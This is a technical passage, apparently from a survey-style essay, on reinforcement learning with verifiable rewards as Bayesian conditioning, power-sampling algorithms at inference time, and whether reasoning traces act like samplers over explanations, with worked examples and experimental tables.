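The first term doesn't depend on p, and the second is largest when p equals p*. The best model is therefore the base model with each trace's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates this proof for models that act over many steps.

To interpret p* as a posterior, we need evidence to condition on. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves p* unchanged and makes e^(r/β) equal to 1 for right traces and e^(−1/β) for wrong ones. We can treat these values as likelihoods, where the evidence is a signal that a right trace always produces and a wrong trace produces with probability e^(−1/β). The table shows the result for a question that the base model gets right 20% of the time.

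| β | Chance that a wrong trace sets off the signal | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.97 |

With β = 1, for example, the accuracy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37) = 0.40. As β approaches zero, so does the chance that a wrong trace sets off the signal, and p* approaches the base model conditioned on a correct answer. The right traces keep their relative probabilities at every β.

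When β is exactly zero, the objective does not preserve those proportions, and a model that always repeats one correct trace scores as well as any other. Korbak and colleagues call the general problem distribution collapse. They note that it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because maximising reward alone gives no incentive to keep producing text that isn't optimal. They also cite earlier work on translation, summarisation and code in which training on reward made outputs less fluent and more repetitive.

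They identify the best model but do not show that training reaches it. The network may be unable to represent the target distribution, and they describe their account as preliminary. They also separate choosing a target from approximating it, so a model could sample from the same target when it answers, without any training. Researchers have tried to reproduce the gains of reinforcement learning this way.

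### Where RLVR departs from the posterior

Developers who train on checked answers often weaken the penalty or drop it. This may matter less than the theory suggests, because a short run with small steps also stays near the base model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early when training on human preferences. But stopping early only limits the distance from the base model, while the penalty also determines which nearby distribution is best.

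Zhou and colleagues analyse the individual training steps. With a reward of 0 or 1, each step moves the model towards its current posterior given a right answer, at a rate proportional to the model's accuracy on the question. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, changes this rate by dividing the rewards by their spread across a group of attempts. They conclude that training favours easier questions with or without this division. The table shows how strongly training pushes on a single score that controls the model's odds of being right.

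| Current accuracy | Maximising log P(y given x) | GRPO | Plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Reinforcement learning gives hard questions little weight compared with maximising log P(y | x). But its updates are largest on questions that the model gets right half of the time, and they shrink as the model masters those questions.

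If one training step reached the posterior, further steps would change nothing, because conditioning twice on the same event is the same as conditioning once. Real steps go only part of the way, and each starts from a slightly distorted model. For a single question, training on the plain reward takes the model through the same distributions as training on log P(y | x), so the three-trace model again ends up multiplying in 77% of the traces that reach the right answer.

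Pass@k can test whether a trained model has reached the target p*. With a reward of 0 or 1, p* multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β) on every question, so a model that reached it would be at least as accurate as the base model on each question, and its pass@k would be at least as high for every k. But Zhou and colleagues cite work by Yue and others in which models trained with reinforcement learning had a lower pass@k than their base models, because right answers to hard questions had become rarer. Those models either did not reach p* or did not generalize it to new questions.

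Methods that match a distribution are meant to prevent this. FlowRL, a 2025 training method, applies a GFlowNet-like objective to mathematics and code, so that a trace's probability depends on its reward but the best trace doesn't get all the probability. Zhou and colleagues report that on harder benchmarks their variational method's lead grows with k, though they measure that lead against imitation and the base model. Sun and colleagues found that their GFlowNet model's traces were more varied and more probable than those of a model trained on solutions.

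Even perfect conditioning keeps the base model's biases among the answers it allows. In the random-integer test, Hu and colleagues also used PPO to reward GPT-J for any valid number. The model learned to give valid numbers, but their distribution was still far from uniform. Conditioning the base model on giving a valid number would have kept its skew among those numbers.

### A passed check is not evidence about a cause

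The click in the workshop is evidence about the machine, whereas a passed check is a condition the developer places on the trace. When the trained model is given a new machine, nobody has checked its answer yet. Training can therefore produce exactly the posterior described above and still move the model away from the posterior over causes.

Suppose a developer trains a model on many examples of machines that click, each labelled with the fault a mechanic identified. Maximising the average of log P(y | x), where x is the symptom and y is the fault, leads the model to the posterior over causes, as in amortised inference. In this example, the posterior is 0.2 for the battery, 0.5 for the fuse and 0.3 for the motor.

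If a model that already has these probabilities gets a reward of 1 for naming the true fault, its average reward for naming a part is that part's probability. With a penalty of β = 0.2, the best model names the battery 7% of the time, the fuse 76% and the motor 17%. With no penalty, it always names the fuse. Reinforcement learning makes the model more accurate here by distorting a correct posterior. This conflict would arise in diagnosis or forecasting, but not in mathematics, where each question has one right answer.

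### Lucky guesses and rationalisation

A right answer is imperfect evidence of sound reasoning. Take a question with four options, and suppose the model reasons soundly in 5% of its traces and guesses at random in the rest. Sound traces contribute 0.05 to the probability of a right answer, and lucky guesses contribute 0.95 × 0.25, or about 0.24. Conditioning on a right answer therefore raises the share of sound traces from 5% to only 17%. Training on such traces mostly teaches the model to guess, and its guesses on new four-option questions will still be right only about 25% of the time.

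When a model sees the answer while it writes, it can also reason backwards from the answer. The exact posterior P(z | x, y) contains only traces that the model could have written without the answer, in proportion to how likely it was to write them. Showing a model the answer and asking for a derivation gives a different distribution, and training may not remove the difference. Phan and colleagues tried a variational method in which a guide model saw the answer. At first its traces shrank until they were empty, because short traces tended to receive higher weights. After they adjusted the training, the guide wrote an ordinary trace until near the end and then inserted the right answer, regardless of what the trace had concluded. In one run, its divergence from the model without the answer was about 0.61 up to the final-answer section and 42.5 within it.

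Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured subtler forms of this. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Thinking chat questions with finished responses and asked for the reasoning in between. One of their measures was how much better a model could predict each token of the trace when it could see the response. Telling Qwen to hide the response until the end slightly reduced the overlap in wording but raised this measure from 47.5 to 52.5. They compare this to people who are told not to think of a white bear and then think of one. The measurement doesn't establish that mechanism, but it shows that a trace can depend on the response without repeating its words. Asking first for an abstract outline of the steps lowered the measure to 33.3.

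Peng and colleagues then trained other models on traces that a larger model had written while seeing the response. Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0% to 33.3%. When the traces came from a model they had trained to write outlines first, it fell to 44.2%. They attribute much of the drop to a confident style of reasoning that works only when the answer is already known. However, the training questions contained little comparable mathematics, which could have lowered the score by itself. In a separate comparison on open-ended questions, training on traces written without the response gave a score of 45.2, and training on traces written with it gave 44.0. That gap is far smaller than the fall on AIME, so seeing the response may explain only part of the fall.

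## Sampling algorithms that run when the model answers

A sampling algorithm can steer a model's answers towards a target distribution as the model produces them, without changing the weights, whereas training moves the model towards a target beforehand. A program outside the model proposes texts, scores them with the model's probabilities or a second model, and selects which to keep. Much recent work targets the power distribution because it requires no known answers, checker or training.

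### Power sampling

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) builds on other researchers' finding that models trained with reinforcement learning mostly write text to which the base model already gives a high probability. This suggested that training only sharpens the base model's distribution, moving probability towards outputs that were already likely. If so, one could define a sharpened distribution and sample from it directly. Karan and Du used the power distribution with α = 4, so a text that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

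Lowering the temperature to 1/α does not sample from this distribution, because temperature rescales the probabilities at every token, whereas the power distribution rescales the probabilities of complete texts. Karan and Du show the difference with texts of two tokens, each either a or b. The text ab has weight 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa never occurs. (The weights add up to 0.90, but only their ratios matter.) The table shows how each method chooses the first token when α = 2.

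| Method | Weight of a | Weight of b | Chance of starting with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.40 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 44% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.50² = 0.25 | 39% |
| Power distribution | 0.40² = 0.16 | 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 | 56% |

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of a token's possible continuations and then squares the sum. The power distribution squares each probability before adding, so it favours a token with one very likely continuation over a token with several less likely ones. Karan and Du see this as a kind of planning, since a token can be likely overall and still lead only to texts that are each unlikely.

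To sample from the power distribution, they use Metropolis-Hastings in blocks:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program accepts the new version with the Metropolis-Hastings probability for the power distribution. Otherwise it keeps the old version.
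4. After ten proposals, the model adds another block, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 on the longer text until the text ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The random position can fall in any earlier block, so even a late proposal can replace the first line. The acceptance ratio is P(new)⁴ / P(old)⁴, multiplied by the usual correction for how likely the model is to propose each version.

In the repair-count example, the trace that miscounts the days has probability 0.40 and the trace that multiplies correctly has 0.35. For simplicity, suppose the model proposes whole traces at temperature 1, so the acceptance ratio is (P(new) / P(old))³. If the current trace multiplies correctly and the model proposes the miscount, the ratio is (0.40 / 0.35)³ = 1.49, and the program always accepts. It accepts the opposite move only 67% of the time, because the algorithm compares the traces' probabilities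 without checking whether the days were counted correctly.

Each proposal rewrites half of the text on average, so the computation per token grows with the length of the answer. With N proposals per block of B tokens, the model generates about N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as usual for an answer of T tokens. The average answer on the MATH-500 competition problems had 679 tokens, so with N = 10 and B = 192 the model generates about 8.8 times the usual number. For an answer of 8,000 tokens, it would generate about 104 times the usual number.

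### How much low temperature gains by itself

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

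Power sampling improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 25.2 points, but low temperature alone provides 19.4 of them without extra compute. The elaborate sampler adds the remaining 5.8, which is still a substantial gain for a method that uses no correct answers.

Power sampling also beat GRPO on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with all three models. The largest margin was on Phi, where power sampling scored 73.2% and GRPO 13.4%. However, Phi scored 21.3% before the mathematics training, which made it worse at programming, so this margin is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve.

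The samples also stayed varied. On MATH-500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO for every k above 1 and matched the base model at large k. This difference is unexpected if both methods only sharpen the same distribution. The GRPO outputs clustered at the highest base-model likelihoods, while the power samples were more spread out.

### A test on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the same sampler on newer models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and added problems from the AIME competition. For standard sampling, they used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens. They averaged results over eight runs for both standard sampling and power sampling, and ran greedy decoding once.

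| Benchmark and model | Greedy | Standard sampling | Power sampling | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
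| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than standard sampling. On AIME it had no consistent advantage, and the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a sampler that favors likely text may well produce more of it.

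Much of the gap between the gains of 2.35 and 25.2 points comes from the different baselines. Karan and Du measured the 25.2-point gain against temperature 1. Against low temperature, their gains on the three models were 5.8, 7.8 and 3.0 points, not far above what Zhang and colleagues found against temperature 0.6.

The trained models differ too. Relative to sampling at temperature 0.25, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of the GRPO gain on Karan and Du's two Qwen models. Relative to sampling at temperature 0.6, it recovers only 18% to 27% on the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO training was more effective, adding about 13 points on each model, so how close power sampling comes to reinforcement learning depends heavily on the training run it is compared with.

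Length is probably the most important difference on AIME. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072 but kept 16 blocks and ten proposals per block. If the blocks are equal, each has 512 tokens instead of 192, and Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more proposals. The sampler may have been further from its target on AIME than on short answers. Each year's competition has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points in the greedy column. This configuration failed on these problems, but a longer Markov chain might do better.

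### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

To find the source of the trained model's advantage, Zhang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version on the same text as it grew. When the models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

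On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, the base model scored 10.0%, this hybrid 18.4% and the trained model 19.3%. The hybrid therefore recovered 90.5% of the gain from training (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). The borrowed tokens also changed what the base model wrote after them. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

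All of the hybrid's responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to start with this word and let it write the rest itself, it scored 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. The 35% is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and separate runs of the unmodified base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

Choices after the opening added another 5.2 points, more than the opening itself. To test whether a likely token was enough at those positions, the experimenters forced "Alright" and then used the *base* model's most likely token wherever the two models differed. This scored 14.7%, so most of the later gain came from tokens that the base model ranked lower. Sharpening the base distribution makes those tokens rarer at the points where they help.

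Zhang and colleagues examined successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three quarters of the replacements in these responses changed ordinary content words, and only 2% involved openings or pauses such as "Wait". Forcing "Wait" into the base model's text by a fixed rule lowered accuracy to 4.5%, which suggests that a word introducing a check is useful only where there is something to check.

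Bayes' rule offers one way to interpret the small number of disagreements. Given the text so far, conditioning on a right answer changes the probability of a next token t to

P(t | right) = P(t) × P(right | t) / P(right).

Most tokens barely change the chance that the final answer is right, so the last fraction is close to 1 and a conditioned model would write them about as often as the original model. The two models would differ much at only a few decisions. The observed pattern fits this, though other forms of training could also leave most token probabilities nearly unchanged.

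The opening word fits the posterior account less well. Starting with "Alright" raised the success rate from 10.0% to 13.2%, so if the effect were the same on every problem, conditioning on success would make this opening about a third more likely. The trained model consistently opens with "Alright", while the base model rarely repeats an opening. On this evidence, training raised the probability of "Alright" well above its posterior value, probably because it kept reinforcing a habit only slightly better than the alternatives.

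The hybrid also kept more variety than the trained model. Within 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model, though its lead over the base model was not statistically clear. The hybrid runs both models at every token, which makes it useful for finding where the gain lies but impractical for answering questions.

### Faster samplers

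Metropolis-Hastings is slow partly because each proposal has to wait for the previous decision. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) instead use sequential Monte Carlo, which grows many texts in parallel. They prove that, among methods that choose each token using only the text so far, sampling at temperature 1/α keeps the texts' weights as stable as possible. At that temperature, the program multiplies a text's weight at each token by the sum of the next-token probabilities, each raised to the power α, so a text loses more weight where the model is less certain how to continue. With α = 4, two options at 0.97 and 0.03 multiply the weight by 0.89, whereas two equally likely options multiply it by 0.125.

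With Qwen2.5-7B, Azizi and colleagues' method scored 71.5% on MATH-500 and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary decoding. Metropolis-Hastings scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long. That score and the one for ordinary sampling are identical to Karan and Du's, so the comparison doesn't clearly replicate their result. On HumanEval with the same model, Azizi and colleagues report 64.0% for ordinary sampling and a 12-point gain from Metropolis-Hastings, while Karan and Du report 32.9% and a 29-point gain.

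*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) generates possible continuations and uses them to estimate which next steps are more likely under the power distribution, without running a Markov chain. It is typically 2.5 to 3.5 times slower than standard decoding, but up to ten times faster than the Metropolis-Hastings version.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, keep the Markov chain but change where it rewrites the text. They observe that a proof may depend on one early choice of strategy, followed by hundreds of tokens that carry it out. If the choice comes at token 20 of 600, a random cut falls early enough to revise it only 3% of the time. Later cuts rewrite details within the same strategy. Their sampler cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, and corrects the acceptance ratio to keep the target distribution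 the same. In a simplified model of reasoning as a branching tree, they prove that the time to converge depends on the number of decisions instead of the number of tokens.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu report consistent improvements over earlier samplers, including on problems from AIME 2026. This suggests that the failure on AIME found by Zhang and colleagues may not apply to every power sampler. However, Zhang and colleagues also tried one targeted version that made changes only at positions where they expected the base and trained models to differ, and it brought no gain.

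In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) also concentrate on uncertain positions. Their program skips blocks in which the model is confident throughout, and considers five rewrites at each step instead of one. It is up to 12.6 times faster than Metropolis-Hastings. For speed, it omits part of the correction to the acceptance ratio, so it samples from the power distribution only approximately. They found that the version allowed to revise the whole text produced more likely texts than the Metropolis-Hastings sampler, and was also more accurate on mathematics and science. Accuracy may therefore not depend on reaching the power distribution.

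### Whether the samplers reach their target

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that these samplers don't reach their target distribution at practical compute budgets. The probabilities of long texts differ enormously. If one rewrite has a log-probability 10 higher than another, it is already about 22,000 times as likely under the base model, and α = 4 raises that ratio to e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. At such ratios, a sampler behaves much like a program that always keeps the more likely text. In their diagnostics, Metropolis-Hastings chains got stuck at likely texts and stopped exploring as α increased.

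In Power-SMC, the importance weights concentrated on a few texts, as they tend to in high dimensions. With 64 texts generated in parallel, the effective sample size fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. Changing α hardly affected the likelihoods of the final samples, although it changes the target distribution a great deal.

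If the samplers mainly select likely texts, a simpler selection rule should work about as well. Best-of-N generates N complete texts and keeps the one with the highest score, here the average log-probability per token. Talwar and colleagues also tested a variant that generates 16 texts in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

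| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Model trained towards the power distribution | Failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

On MATH-500, the copying variant comes within about a point of Power-SMC on every model. It does worse than Power-SMC on GPQA Diamond's science questions, where plain best-of-N is ahead by about one question in 198. So selection accounts for most of the improvement on MATH-500, but no single selection rule reproduces all the results.

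Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu report that their sampler beat best-of-N in most settings at a similar token budget. This doesn't show that the sampler reaches the power distribution, since a sampler can search better than best-of-N without reaching its target distribution.

To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues trained each model to match its own power distribution (last row of the table). They used the equivalence between penalised reinforcement learning and conditioning. If the reward is β(α − 1) times the logarithm of the base model's probability, where β is the strength of the penalty, the target is exactly the power distribution. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this gave the best score of any method, and on GPQA Diamond it reached 41.0%, compared with 35.9% for ordinary sampling. Approximating the power distribution more closely can therefore improve scores.

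On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the same training produced texts too short to be useful. Every additional token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so short texts tend to be more probable, and raising the probabilities to the fourth power exaggerates this. The approximate samplers avoid this problem because they don't get close to the target distribution. Karan and Du's samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary samples, which is another sign that they may not have come from the true power distribution.

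### Sharpening against marginalising

Even a perfect power sampler can make the right answer less likely, as the repair-count example showed for α = 3. With Karan and Du's α = 4, the probabilities are:

| Trace | Answer | Ordinary | Raised to the fourth power | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies 3 by 4 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.0256 | 0.575 |
| Multiplies 3 by 5 | 15 | 0.35 | 0.0150 | 0.337 |
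| Adds up 3 five times | 15 | 0.25 | 0.0039 | 0.088 |

The probability of the wrong answer, 12, rises from 40% to about 57%. A vote over 101 power samples would return 12 about 94% of the time, while the same vote over ordinary samples almost always returns 15.

Marginalising adds up the probability of all the routes to an answer, so an answer gains from having several. Sharpening compares individual texts, so an answer whose probability is split between several routes can lose to one with a single likely route. In such cases the two methods can choose different answers, and either can be right, depending on the question.

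Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) looked for this conflict in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. They drew eight ordinary traces for each problem and compared a plain vote with one that weighted each trace by the cube of its probability. Ordinary sampling already draws traces in proportion to their probability, so with enough traces the weighted vote estimates each answer's share of the power distribution with α = 4. They tested three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics and physics. Weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, by up to 18.5 points.

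In one representative setting, the weighting raised the average probability of a right answer from 0.433 to 0.464, but the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072. For example, suppose the right answer has probability 0.40 and ten wrong answers have 0.06 each, so the right answer wins a vote. If sharpening raises the right answer to 0.45 and gives the other 0.55 to a single wrong answer, a single random attempt is more likely to be right than before, but a vote over many attempts picks the wrong answer.

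These were not fresh samples from a power sampler, however. When log-probabilities differ as much as Talwar and colleagues describe, one of the eight traces often carries almost all the weight, so the weighted vote is close to picking the most likely trace. For two of the models, the weighted vote's score on mathematics and physics fell between the scores of a single trace and a plain vote. For the weakest model, Nemotron-4B, it scored 15.7% on mathematics, below the 21.5% of a single trace. Yang and colleagues checked that weighting agrees with repeated sampling, but they used a different set of questions and weighted texts from Power-SMC instead of ordinary samples.

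Wang and colleagues also saw accuracy drop when they weighted votes by the probability of each text, which roughly corresponds to α = 2. Yang and colleagues propose a gentler weighting that depends only on a trace's rank among the eight and stops increasing near the top. Its accuracy was never more than about a point below that of the plain vote, and was higher in five of the nine combinations, by at most 1.5 points.

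### When a reward model supplies the evidence

A sampler guided by a second model's scores can target a true posterior, unlike a power sampler. In particle methods such as those of Puri and others, a reward model scores the partial traces after each step, and the program resamples them by score. If the final score is the probability that a trace passes some check, the target is the distribution of traces that pass, and the reward model supplies the likelihood.

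Suppose the reward model gives the miscounting trace a score of 0.3 and the two correct traces 0.7 each. The weights are then 0.12, 0.245 and 0.175, so the probability of the right answer rises from 60% to 78%. If we apply the same scores to the power distribution with α = 4, it reaches only 63%, because sharpening has already shifted the prior towards the miscount.

Sampling from this posterior is also less sensitive than best-of-N to a single mistaken score from the same reward model. Suppose the model writes a strange, wrong trace once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 0.99. The posterior probability of this trace is only about 0.2%, because it is rare under the prior. Best-of-N with 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of generating the trace at least once, and then always selects it because it has the highest score. Posterior sampling offers little protection if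 the reward model also gives a high score to a common mistake.

How closely the samples match a posterior depends on the scores, and reward models often do not produce calibrated probabilities. A correct sampler uses the scores of partial traces to guide the search, then removes their influence from the final weights. A sampler that multiplies in a new score after every step without this correction penalizes long traces more times than short ones, and so draws from a different distribution.

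### From built samplers to ordinary traces

The success of a sampler that uses an outside program to reject candidates shows only that the base model's distribution contained useful traces and that the program's criterion helped find them. It doesn't show that the model runs a similar procedure when it writes an ordinary trace, because no outside program rejects candidates then.

The improvement implies that ordinary generation was not sampling from the sharpened distribution. If it had been, a correct Metropolis-Hastings chain would have left the distribution of answers unchanged, however long it ran. Trained reasoning models could be closer to the sharpened distribution, but the token replacements suggest that their advantage comes largely from choices to which the base model assigns lower probability.

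When power sampling brings no gain on AIME, the base model's likelihood may be a poor guide to correct solutions, or the sampler may be failing to reach likely texts. The result doesn't count against the idea that a reasoning model weighs explanations by how well they fit the evidence, because the power distribution has no separate term for fit.

Power samplers need the probability of every token, so all these experiments used open-weight models, none with more than about 9 billion parameters.

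## Whether a single trace proposes and weighs explanations

A reasoning model's trace often reads like a search. The model suggests an idea, checks it against the question, writes "Wait" and tries something else. If such text carries out a sampling algorithm, as the procedural claim holds, the model must drop candidates at rates that depend on how well they fit, and dropping them must change the answer.

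### Trial and checking as rejection sampling

Suppose a model is diagnosing the machine that clicks. It proposes a faulty part, drawn according to the probabilities in the repair records, then works out how likely a machine with that fault is to click. If it accepts the part with that probability and otherwise proposes again, it is doing rejection sampling, and its answers follow the posterior of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 exactly.

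A trace is more likely to contain a flat verdict, such as "batteries rarely click, so it isn't the battery". If the model accepts any part with a likelihood above 0.4, it always rejects the battery and always accepts the fuse and the motor. It then never answers "battery", and it answers "fuse" 75% of the time and "motor" 25% of the time. Both rules can produce the same text in a single trace, so an experimenter needs many runs to distinguish them.

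The source of the proposals also matters. A language model has read about the click before it proposes anything, so its first ideas may already follow the posterior. If they do, checking them against the click counts the same evidence twice and can move the answers away from the posterior. The accepted parts then have weights of 0.2 × 0.1, 0.5 × 0.5 and 0.3 × 0.9, which makes the motor the most common answer. To avoid this, the model should check a proposal only against evidence that the proposal does not already reflect.

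| Procedure | Battery | Fuse | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose from the prior, accept with probability equal to the likelihood | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Propose from the prior, accept if the likelihood is above 0.4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Propose from the posterior, accept with probability equal to the likelihood | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| As in the first row, but never retry a rejected part | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

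### Traces that remember and stop when satisfied

The last row of the table shows how remembering rejected explanations can distort the result. A model that has just dismissed the battery is unlikely to propose it again in the next line, because the dismissal is still in the text. Rejection sampling must be able to propose the battery again, since the rejection was partly a matter of chance. In the last row, the model chooses among the remaining parts in proportion to their priors and, if only one is left, accepts it by elimination. It blames the motor 55% of the time, almost twice as often as it should.

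A trace also differs from a standard Markov chain because each step can depend on all the earlier text, not only on the current state. The trace becomes a Markov chain if we define the state as the whole text so far, but that chain can never return to an earlier state because the text only gets longer. The usual proof that a Metropolis-Hastings chain converges to the posterior relies on such returns, so it doesn't apply.

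Deciding when to stop causes another problem. Rejection sampling should stop at the first accepted candidate, but a Metropolis-Hastings chain should run for a length that doesn't depend on whether the current candidate looks good. If the workshop chain stops as soon as it reaches the fuse because that is the best explanation, it will return the fuse every time.

A trace with a memory could still approximate a posterior in a different way. The model could list every part it can generate, weight each one by its prior times its likelihood, and choose one at random in proportion to those weights. For three parts, this gives the exact posterior without any wasted proposals. When there are too many candidates to list, it gives an approximation that depends on which ones the model listed. In either case, the final choice has to follow the weights, because a model that always picks the top entry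 is optimising rather than sampling.

These procedures would produce different patterns in long traces. In true rejection sampling, the number of rejected candidates is independent of which candidate the model finally accepts, so the motor makes up 30% of the answers accepted at the first proposal and 30% of those accepted at the fifth. If the model never retries a rejected part, the motor's share rises from 30% at the first proposal to 39% at the second and 93% at the third. An experimenter could test for this difference by collecting many traces for one question, grouping them by the number of rejected candidates and comparing the answers.

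### Backtracking and verification

The best-known study of search within traces concerns a simpler kind of problem. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small open-weight models on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

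The researchers used another language model to look for four behaviours in the traces. Two correspond to the steps of a sampler: verification (checking an intermediate result) and backtracking (abandoning an approach after finding an error). The other two are setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

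To test whether the behaviours caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on example traces that contained them and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as those with right ones if they showed the same behaviours. When the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at roughly 30–35%. Extra tokens alone were therefore not enough here, although filler text has helped some larger models in other experiments.

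This is good evidence that learning to try, check and abandon ideas makes a model better at search problems, but much weaker evidence of posterior sampling. A Countdown solution either reaches the target or doesn't, so the only useful check is to accept every success and reject every failure. The score doesn't depend on how often the model finds each of several valid solutions. A systematic, non-random search through the combinations would do as well as a sampler.

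The study also shows that these behaviours are hard to count. Early in training, Qwen wrote explicit checks, such as noting that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it listed attempted solutions until it found the right one, without evaluating them in words. The network still had to detect the failures, since it moved on from them. A reader who searches traces for phrases like "let me check" would conclude that verification had declined.

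### Answers from intermediate points

If a trace works like a Markov chain, its final answer is one draw and its earlier states are others, so pooling them should give a better answer than taking the last one. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, tried something similar with seven open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They generated one greedy trace for each problem and divided it at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They had the model continue from each division to a final answer, then took the most common answer.

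This answer was more accurate than the original one by up to 13% on AIME 2024 and up to 10% on AIME 2025, which is only about four problems and three problems. The continuations tended to agree early on problems the model got right, but often fluctuated between many answers on problems it got wrong. In some cases, most continuations reached the right answer and the original trace went wrong near its end.

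The result fits the idea of a chain whose last state is not special, but voting is a simpler explanation. The method takes a vote over many continuations, and a vote over independent traces also usually beats a single greedy trace. Hammoud and colleagues compared their method with one trace, which uses far less compute, so the comparison doesn't show that sampling from intermediate points works better than sampling from the beginning. Traces continued from a late point also share most of their text, including any early mistakes.

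The token limit may have contributed too. Each call to the model could produce up to 8,192 new tokens, so a trace continued from its halfway point could end up much longer than the original was allowed to be. AIME solutions are often long, and some original traces may have hit the limit. Greedy continuations of a greedy trace should also reproduce it if the preceding text is identical. Where they gave different answers, the cause was presumably how the prompt was reassembled or small numerical differences. These cases show that the end of a greedy trace can be fragile, but not that the model was moving between explanations.

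### Listing and eliminating causal hypotheses

The blicket test is a closer match to the workshop than Countdown or AIME, neither of which has a hidden cause in the world. Developmental psychologists use the test to study how children infer causes. Some objects are "blickets", and depending on the rule, a machine lights up when any blicket is on it or only when all of them are. With eight objects and two possible rules, there are 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses.

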